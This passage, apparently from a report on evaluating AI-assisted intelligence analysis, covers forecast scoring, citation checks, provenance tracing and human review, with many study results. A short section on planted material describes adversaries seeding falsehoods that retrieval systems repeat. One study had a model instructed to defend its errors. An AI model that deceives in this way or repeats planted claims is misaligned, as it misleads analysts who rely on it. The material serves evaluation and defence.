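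Warnings are also hard to score because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. If a model rates an attack as likely and the commander sends reinforcements, the attack may never come, and the forecast will be scored as a mistake. The commander needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if he acts and if he doesn't, but only one can be checked. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now running tests in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

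When a judgment can't be resolved, an office can score forecasts of related events that can. ICD 203 already calls for analysts to name indicators that would change their judgment. If the Norvik managers intend to close the plant for good, they will probably let its gas contract lapse in June and stop hiring. The model can give a probability for each of these events in advance. Accurate forecasts would show that the model understands the plant's business, but not that it is right about what the managers intend. The office should also publish how many judgments its score covers. If 120 of a model's 400 judgments have resolved, the score covers 30 per cent of its work, and probably the part that is easier to check.

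## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

A citation should let a reader see why the model is confident in a claim. To check one, an evaluator finds out whether the source exists, opens, is about the subject and supports the specific claim. She also checks that every claim that needs a source has one. A program can run the first two checks on thousands of citations overnight, but the fourth requires reading the source. Together, these five checks would catch most of the 14 kinds of sourcing failure listed in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC.

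Suppose a model's reports contain 200 citations, and the evaluator drops each one at the first check it fails.

| Check | Citations that fail | Citations left |
|---|---|---|
| **The source exists** | 6 | 194 |
| **It opens** | 10 | 184 |
| **It is about the subject** | 14 | 170 |
| **It supports the specific claim** | 50 | 120 |

The 120 good citations are 60 per cent of the original 200 but 71 per cent of the 170 that reached the last check, so a buyer should ask for the whole table.

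### Whether the source exists

The evaluator looks up the title, author, date and any reference number in a catalogue and checks that they all belong to the same record. For cables or contracts, the catalogue is the office's own register. Asking a language model is a poor substitute. *GhostCite* (2026) found that models judging whether citations were valid were right only 38 per cent of the time on average, worse than guessing.

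The same study found that 13 models invented between 14 and 95 per cent of the references they supplied. The rate rose from 28 per cent for publications dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025. This is a problem for analysts because they mostly ask about recent events.

People also miss invented references, in both court filings and scholarly papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with several databases. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the failure rate from before ChatGPT. They estimate that papers in four collections included about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the growth came from papers in which less than a tenth of the references failed to match, so readers can't avoid the problem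 by skipping a few obviously bad papers. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references were later published in journals, 85 per cent of those references remained.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues did a similar audit for *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

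These counts imply that roughly 0.006 per cent of references in 2025 were invented. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for journal papers in the same archive, PubMed Central, was some 40 times higher, at 0.27 per cent in August 2025. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed number, as Practical Neurology notes, and invented papers often don't have one. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the precision of the audit's automated check as 91 per cent, but the team didn't estimate how many invented references the check missed. Zhao and colleagues think their figure is a lower bound, though any growth in references to real but unindexed sources would inflate it.

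Researchers who work on language models also make this mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting.

Automated detectors can also overstate how many references are invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of references in recent surveys of language models were phantoms. The method had extracted and classified many references wrongly, and a recheck using the source files of 50 surveys found a rate of about 0.14 per cent. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as invented. An office should therefore have someone check each flagged reference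 before counting it as invented.

Some references can't be checked, perhaps because the evaluator lacks the clearance, and how these are counted can change the hallucination rate. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports that 89.8 per cent of 500 model answers about orthodontics contained a hallucination if an uncheckable citation counted as one, and 74.2 per cent if it didn't. Giving uncheckable citations a separate label, as with claims of unknown truth, lets the evaluator publish both figures.

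### Whether it opens

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by eight models with search and two research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the addresses didn't open. The researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. For 3 to 13 per cent of all the addresses, the archive had no copy, and the model had probably invented the address.

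Dead links and invented links need different fixes. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1 per cent dead links but only 3.5 per cent invented ones, so a fresher search index would remove most of its failures. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 18.5 per cent dead links and 13.3 per cent invented ones, so a fresher index would help it much less. The archive is incomplete, so this method will count some real pages as inventions. These models are now old, but repeating the test on newer ones needs only a short program.

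Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool to test their own links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the paper also lists 1.8 per cent of its final links as probably invented. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of the models' links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A model can also replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim, so the evaluator should check support after any replacement.

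### Whether it is on the subject

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Many citations led to real but useless pages. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations".

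A cited page can also be relevant but the wrong kind of source. Perplexity cited a satirical column to support a claim about hostility to Tesla owners and didn't identify it as satire. The equivalent in an intelligence office would be citing a government's press release as evidence of what its army did.

The journalists found sourcing problems serious enough to mislead a user in 31 per cent of answers, more than for any other kind of fault. Gemini's rate was 72 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18 per cent. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers.

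The study's design may have made Gemini look worse. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The graders also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the study doesn't appear to have been repeated. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The nearest thing to a successor is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found many accurate answers but inconsistent attribution.

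### Whether it supports the claim

In one of the EBU's examples, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. The same mistake could easily happen in intelligence work, where a model could treat a file that doesn't mention centrifuges as evidence that there were none on board.

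Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a test called ALCE, and later studies still borrow its two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their cited sources, read together ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that contribute to a fully supported sentence ÷ all citations

A citation doesn't contribute if its source doesn't support the sentence on its own and the sentence's other sources support it without that source. Each row below contains one sentence from an invented paragraph about the Norvik plant.

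| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Supported | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Norvik plant stopped making ammonia on 14 March.** | Port bulletin: it stopped on 14 March | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| **Its gas supply had failed.** | Port bulletin: the gas supply failed. Union newsletter: a one-day strike in January | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| **Halden Energy owns this plant and another at Torsund.** | Company register: Halden owns Norvik. Land registry: Halden owns Torsund | Yes | 2 of 2 |
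| **The Norvik plant employs 600 people.** | No source cited | No | none cited |
| **It made 400,000 tonnes of ammonia last year.** | Ministry yearbook: 300,000 tonnes | No | 0 of 1 |
| **Strikes have stopped it twice this year.** | Union newsletter: one strike | No | 0 of 1 |
| **Score** | | **Recall 3 ÷ 6 = 50%** | **Precision 4 ÷ 7 = 57%** |

The newsletter adds nothing to the second sentence, because the bulletin is enough. Both registers count in the third, because neither covers both plants.

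ALCE doesn't give credit for partial support. If the newsletter had mentioned low gas pressure, it would still count as irrelevant to the second sentence. Gao and colleagues automated the scoring with a classifier that tests whether one text implies another. Its results matched human judgments in 85 per cent of cases for recall and 78 per cent for precision.

High scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could copy out the first search result, cite it and score almost perfectly. They also had ChatGPT answer from memory, then added the best-matching passages as citations. These answers were nearly as accurate as those it wrote from retrieved passages (38 compared with 40), but their citation recall was 27 per cent instead of 74.

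### "Cited but Not Verified"

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the accounting firm PwC, tests research agents whose reports resemble what an analyst might ask for. The test used 14 models and 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program paired every citation with the sentences it appeared to support and fetched the cited page. Another model judged whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in those sentences. This table lists eight of the models.

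| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the subject | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
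| **OSS-120B** | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94 per cent of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but the share of cited pages that supported the claim ranged from 24 to 77 per cent. By this measure, the pages GPT-5.4 cited didn't support the claim more than half the time. A reader who clicked on a few of its links might reasonably have missed this, because the pages worked and were about the right subject.

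Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar requests) that two of the models could make for each report. This table gives the percentage of claims supported at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

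The average drop of 42 per cent reported in the paper is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79 per cent of its starting rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28 per cent. At every limit, at least 92 per cent of links worked and were on the subject. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that a model that has gathered many sources is worse at tracking which source each fact came from.

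### How far to trust the result

The paper calls its support measure "factual accuracy", which is misleading. The judge gave a zero if the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. GPT-5.4's rate was 48 per cent, but many of the other 52 per cent of its claims may have been true and had the wrong page attached.

The method of pairing claims with citations also lowers the scores. A citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and the judge checks each source against each sentence separately. In the Norvik paragraph, the yearbook would have to support the sentence about 600 employees as well as the one about output. The ownership sentence would fail against both registers, because neither covers both plants. A strict judge would pass two of the eight pairs, or 25 per cent, although ALCE gives the paragraph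 a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of 57 per cent.

Shortening the source text may also have affected the support scores. For the relevance check, the program cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. This should have had little effect on the relevance scores, since the opening of a document usually shows what it is about. The paper doesn't mention a cut for the support check, but if there was one, the judge would have marked a fact on page 30 of a government report as absent.

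Some of the samples appear to be small. The models' success rates at producing a cited report are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which fits a sample of 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30, better than one of 130. If it was 30, the result for the open model Pixtral Large comes from only five reports. The paper gives no sample sizes for the test of search depth. The rates at two tool calls could come from as few as 14 judgments for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, or from more. Even with samples that small, GPT-5.4's decline would be far too large to be due to chance. Claude's decline might then be due to chance, although its rate fell at nearly every step.

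The scoring rules were the same for every number of tool calls, so they can explain the decline only if the reports changed, which is quite possible. A model that searches more may cite longer documents, put more sources on each sentence or write longer passages between citations, and each of these would lower its score. More searching probably does weaken support, but by an uncertain amount. An office can measure the effect in its own system by running the same questions with limits of 5 and 50 calls and having someone check 100 random citations from each against the full source.

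Differences in scoring also make it hard to compare studies. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30 per cent of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, did worse in Onweller and colleagues' test, but that does not necessarily mean citations have got worse.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in that test, and nobody appears to have repeated the search-depth experiment on them. There are some signs of improvement. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references are easier to verify at higher reasoning effort.

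### Small models as judges

A small classifier can run the support check on an office's own computers, which makes it attractive for classified text. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used one to judge reports by a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote 63 reports from a fixed collection of 1,062 research papers. The cited source supported 45 per cent of the model's cited claims when it was given the first 400 characters of each paper it found, and 58 per cent when it was given the first 1,500.

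This is compatible with the finding about tool calls, since reading more of each source is different from gathering more sources. The two results suggest giving a model fewer documents and longer extracts, though results from a model that runs on a laptop may not apply to the largest models.

Chaganti had a second small classifier, made by Vectara, grade the same claims. Its grades also showed that longer extracts help, but they only roughly matched another finding, that with long extracts the model supports its claims equally well whether or not it has the right papers. Changing the score at which the first classifier accepted a claim changed all the support rates, though longer extracts still had higher rates. A small classifier may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a system, even if the rates it gives are unreliable.

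The study also shows why reports shouldn't be judged only on whether their sources support their claims. With 400 characters per paper, the cited sources supported 45 per cent of claims when the model found its own papers and 37 per cent when Chaganti supplied the right ones. But the reports written from supplied papers cited 63 per cent of the papers that experts had relied on, compared with 40 per cent for the others. Chaganti multiplies the two rates for each report to get a combined score. Reports written from supplied papers scored 0.225, against 0.179 for the others. Removing or rewriting weakly supported claims raised the support rate but also lost some of the right sources, so the combined score didn't improve.

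### Whether every claim that needs a source has one

Checking citations one by one misses claims that have no citation. The EBU report describes an answer from Perplexity that named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source. The answer cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC later on, so a reader could easily have thought the names came from there too.

Citation coverage is the share of claims with a supporting source, counting only claims that need one. All six sentences about the Norvik plant need a supporting source and three have one, so coverage is 50 per cent, the same as ALCE's recall. If the model added a judgment, such as "The plant will probably stay shut until autumn", ALCE would count it as a seventh sentence, with no support, and recall would fall to 43 per cent. Coverage would stay at 50 per cent because it excludes judgments, which need reasons but which no single document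 can prove. The evaluator should mark which claims need a source before grading starts, or a model could improve its coverage by presenting facts as opinions.

She also has to decide how close a citation must be to its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answered clinical questions and supported their claims with word-for-word quotations. GPT-4.1 mini had citations for 48 per cent of its claims under the strictest rule for linking citations to claims, and 86 per cent under the loosest. The rule hardly mattered for newer models. Under every rule, Claude Opus 5 had citations for 98 per cent of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 100 per cent.

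These figures count claims that have a citation, whether or not it supports them. But nearly all of the newer models' quotations matched the source exactly, which makes checking support much faster. A program can confirm that the words are in the document, so a reviewer only has to compare the quotation with the claim. The reviewer is still needed because a model could accurately quote the port bulletin's statement that the Norvik plant stopped on 14 March, but cite it for a claim that the plant has closed permanently.

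## Tracing where a claim came from

A document can support a claim word for word even though the model would have written the same claim without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to produce it. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. It might instead cite the second document just because "Berlin" appears in it, which would make the citation incorrect as well as unfaithful.

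Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for matching sources to an answer after it is finished. Readers can't detect this from the text, because a faithful answer and a correct but unfaithful one are identical.

### When a source is withdrawn

Suppose the port authority withdraws its bulletin about the Norvik plant because a clerk confused two plants. The office searches its reports for claims that cite the bulletin and reopens them. If the model wrote one of those claims from memory, that claim may still be true, and the office may delete it for no good reason. It is more dangerous if the bulletin shaped a claim but the model cited something else, because the search will miss that claim and it will stay in circulation. A public list from ODNI includes American agencies' policy on revised and recalled products, but an office can recall only the claims it can connect to the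 source.

Systems that save notes between sessions may also keep repeating the old claim. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a method that withholds remembered material linked to an outdated answer. The method raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 60 to 63 per cent when a complete correction was available, but accuracy fell from 38 to 21 per cent when the correction was missing or unreliable. An office that withdraws a source should therefore give the system a verified replacement if one is available.

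### Altering the source and asking again

To test whether a date came from the file, an evaluator can change 14 March to 17 March throughout the file and ask again. If the model now answers 17 March, it used the file. If it still answers 14 March, it probably answered from memory. The question must not contain the date.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these claims had citations, about the same share as for claims taken from the documents.

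The result depends on how the evaluator makes the change. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept the original date 8.5 per cent of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6 per cent of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Small, plausible changes are therefore the better test. An early version of the experiment also left document titles unaltered, so a model could read the original date in a heading, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

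In 140 of 420 cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value but also stated the original and said the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the documents. Counting them as memory would raise the share of the model's answers attributed to memory from 13 to 47 per cent. An analyst would want the model to flag such conflicts, so an evaluator should count these answers separately.

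Claims are more likely to come from memory when the facts are well known. In the main test, 13.2 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's claims came from memory for the 220 values it could produce without documents, compared with 2.9 per cent for the 205 it couldn't. An office should therefore worry more about background paragraphs than about last week's cables, though larger commercial models have memorised more and may behave differently.

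A classifier that checked whether the documents supported each claim did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had drawn from memory. This was partly the classifier's failure, because the altered documents contradicted those claims and a good support check would have detected that. With unaltered documents, even a perfect support check would fail, because a passage that contains a claim supports it whether the model took the claim from the passage or from memory.

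### Planting words and removing documents

Wallat and colleagues instead copied a short phrase from a model's answer into another document and asked the model again. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, then cited the altered document for the phrase in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, and the researchers ran no control.

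Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation in 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 per cent on a third and 2.9 per cent on a set of web pages. Without the planted words, the model never cited those passages for the same claims. None of the three search agents that developers had trained from this model to give correct answers did better, and one did slightly worse.

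These results show that citations can follow wording, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite that one. Altering a fact gives clearer evidence of where the answer came from.

Replacing or removing documents is a good test of a whole system. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two medical models with almost the same accuracy, about 75 per cent. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, the model trained only to get answers right lost 5 points and the one trained to use evidence lost 17, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores would not have shown.

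Removing documents is less informative about individual claims. If two documents contain the same fact, the model can give the same answer when either one is removed. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, removing one passage at a time separated memory from documents only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. Removal also takes a lot of computation. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, needed about 11 runs per question to remove each of ten documents in turn, so they did it for selected examples but not for their full set of 7,405 questions. In one example, seven uncited documents affected the answer, while one of the cited documents hardly did. The count of seven means little because their threshold always labels roughly half of the documents influential, but the example shows why a reviewer needs to see the uncited documents too.

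### When several agents share the work

Research systems often divide a task among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for finding the agent that introduced an error. The method compares each agent's output with its input and sorts the errors into four types. The examples here are invented.

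| Error | What the agent received | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | The plant stopped on 14 March (port bulletin) | A strike stopped the plant on 14 March (port bulletin) |
| **Reliance on uncited input** | The plant employs 600 people (no source) | The plant employs 600 people (company register) |
| **Uncited output** | The plant stopped on 14 March (port bulletin) | The plant stopped on 14 March (no source) |
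| **Insufficient citations** | Halden owns Norvik (company register); Halden owns Torsund (land registry) | Halden owns both plants (company register) |

The method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and checks whether the agent that wrote it represented and cited its input properly. If so, the method finds the passages the sentence relied on and checks the agent that wrote those. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. Hirsch and colleagues applied it to three open-source systems on 20 research questions.

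| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences needing a source that had adequate support** | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| **Orchestrator's own error rate** | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Errors in the final report that began with the orchestrator** | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| **Errors in the final report that were hallucinations** | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's researcher agents made errors in 70.8 per cent of their sentences, yet the tracing method attributed only 14.8 per cent of the errors in the final reports to them. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything the researchers write. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so an orchestrator's mistake can hide an earlier one by a researcher. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open.

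An OpenAI model did the checking, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. That is accurate enough to find a weak component, but not to determine what caused a particular error.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs to AI-Q based on this diagnosis. They replaced the researchers' notes given to the orchestrator with extracts copied from single pages, which had an error rate of only 3.8 per cent. Separately, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 to about 70 per cent. The standard errors are about 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain, but both changes are easy to try.

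An earlier study, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026), examined whether false claims spread when agents revise each other's answers. It tested 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. Across the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

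The hallucination score combines a model's judgment with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts. It is therefore not the share of claims that are false, and agents could improve it by making claims blander. The study suggests that errors needn't multiply at every step, but it gives no reason to treat a third agent's approval as verification, since that agent may make the answer look cleaner while losing correct details.

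### What ICD 206 asks of a source

Even a correctly traced claim is only as reliable as its source. American intelligence agencies follow ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which requires an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the originator, title, date and page, along with an identifier that lets a reader find the document. It should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. For the Norvik shutdown, that means the port authority's bulletin rather than a newspaper's summary of it.

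Analysts must also describe a source's quality when it affects a judgment. They can cover the source's accuracy, age, access, motives and expertise, and whether someone may be using it to deceive. For the bulletin, an analyst might write, "The port authority records gas deliveries directly but has no staff inside the plant." The directive also strongly encourages analysts to summarize which sources matter most to the key judgments and which corroborate or contradict each other.

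In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, agencies may send out a report without full sourcing and add the rest of the sourcing within 30 days. That is understandable, but in these cases a commander may act on a false claim within hours.

In December 2024 ODNI signed a companion standard for open-source and commercial data, including services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to these standards, analysts must say enough about an AI tool for readers to judge what it contributed. If a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should name the original owner and any changes made to the data. An analyst who cites a chatbot therefore still has to find the documents behind its answer.

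### Three articles and one post

Suppose the Norvik file contains these four invented items.

| Date | Item | Its source for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **3 April** | Anonymous post: the plant will close for good | None |
| **4 April** | Trade newsletter | "Reports on social media" |
| **5 April** | Regional newspaper | The newsletter |
| **6 April** | Foreign news site | A translation of the newspaper |

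A model writes, "Three outlets report that the Norvik plant will close for good", and cites all three articles. Each link opens an article about the plant that supports the claim, so all three citations pass. But the only evidence in any of the articles is the same post.

The mistake can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance of closure, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a report based on separate evidence is four times as likely to appear if the closure is real than if it isn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. One such report raises the probability only to 50 per cent. A post from an anonymous account that might spread the rumour whether or not it was true should hardly move the probability from 20 per cent.

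To find the common origin, a reviewer follows each article to the source it names. Where an article names none, she compares dates and looks for shared phrases or mistakes, such as the same misspelling of a manager's name. She then counts origins instead of citations. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* recommends using the source summary for this, because a reader can't tell from 15 endnotes whether they all draw on the same data.

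An evaluator should remove the post and all its repeats together. If she removed one article at a time, the other two would keep the answer the same and she would miss the problem. She can also give the model a second file in which the three outlets separately interviewed the plant's staff, its gas supplier and the regulator. The model should be more confident with this file than with the first, and its answer should include the reason.

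### Planted material

An adversary can create the same pattern deliberately by posting a falsehood and getting others to repeat it. Palmieri and colleagues found documented attacks on the kinds of systems that open-source analysts use, including planting false entries in cyber threat databases.

RAND's *Data Provenance* discusses scoring documents for trustworthiness before a model uses them. Its possible signals include the author's institution and how often others cite the document. Citation counts can mislead, because repeated copying can make a planted claim look well established.

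Faithfulness does not protect a model against planted information, and may make it easier to deceive. A model that always follows its documents will repeat a planted date, as the models in the alteration test usually repeated the false date.

### The record a reviewer needs

To retrace a claim, a reviewer needs more than the finished report and its links.

| What the system saves | What a reviewer can do with it |
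|---|---|
| **The prompt, instructions, model version and settings** | See what the analyst asked and run it again |
| **Every search and every document it returned, cited or not** | Find sources that may have shaped the report without appearing in it |
| **The exact text the model received, with the date** | Check a claim against a page that has since changed |
| **Each agent's input and output** | Find the step where an error entered |
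| **The passage behind each claim and its earliest known source** | Spot repeated reports and reopen claims when somebody withdraws a source |
| **Every change an analyst made** | Separate her mistakes from the model's |

Saved text also makes claims easier to check. Hirsch and colleagues used the pages in each system's log instead of downloading them again, which avoided paywalls and changed pages. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources, such as internet posts, for at least a year. If a report's judgments are meant to hold for a set period, the agency keeps the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

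A log records what the model received, but not which parts it used. For a claim that could set off an irreversible action, the reviewer should alter the key fact in the saved file and run the request again to see whether the claim changes. This should be done while the same model version is still available, because a newer one might answer from the file where the old one relied on memory.

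## Organising human review

A log lets a reviewer retrace a claim, but only if she opens it. Often a senior person just reads the finished report, finds it sensible and signs it. This may catch a clumsy sentence or an odd conclusion, but a reader can't tell a false claim from a true one just by reading a well-written report.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a model's report concludes that a plant will close for good. The reviewer first identifies the claims this conclusion depends on, perhaps that the owner let the gas contract lapse and stopped hiring. She checks each claim against the relevant passage in its source. Then she judges whether the conclusion follows. It may not, even if both claims are true, because an owner planning a long refit might do the same things.

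The reviewer also needs enough time and authority. If she has 15 minutes to check a report with 200 claims, she has 4.5 seconds for each. If she finds a serious fault, she must be able to send the report back even when a commander is waiting for it. An office can check whether she has enough of both by counting how many reports she rejects. If 30 per cent of its reports contain a false claim and she has approved the last hundred, her approval is very little evidence that a report is accurate.

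Expert readers often don't check sources carefully. In the *GhostCite* survey of 30 peer reviewers, 23 didn't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship only after they went back to the underlying intelligence, and a reviewer can sign off without doing that.

### How often people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors and counting how many people catch them.

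The experiment most like reviewing a draft comes from medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty replies unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics, yet 75 per cent of the group thought the drafts were safe. An office therefore shouldn't rely on its reviewers' own opinion of how well review is working.

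Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

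People who catch errors also seem to work differently. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, using a model with planted misinformation. Those who kept the fewest errors tended to read the task carefully first, and several described forming a rough answer before consulting the model. When planning the trip, they copied one to three passages a minute and edited some of them. Those who kept the most errors copied five or six a minute, often whole paragraphs.

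Some participants in the same experiment had doubts, asked the model about them and then accepted its answer. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, but an ordinary model may also defend a mistake, so a reviewer who has doubts should check the source. The study doesn't prove that reading the task first prevents errors, because people careful enough to do so may also differ in other ways.

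### Citations, explanations and warnings

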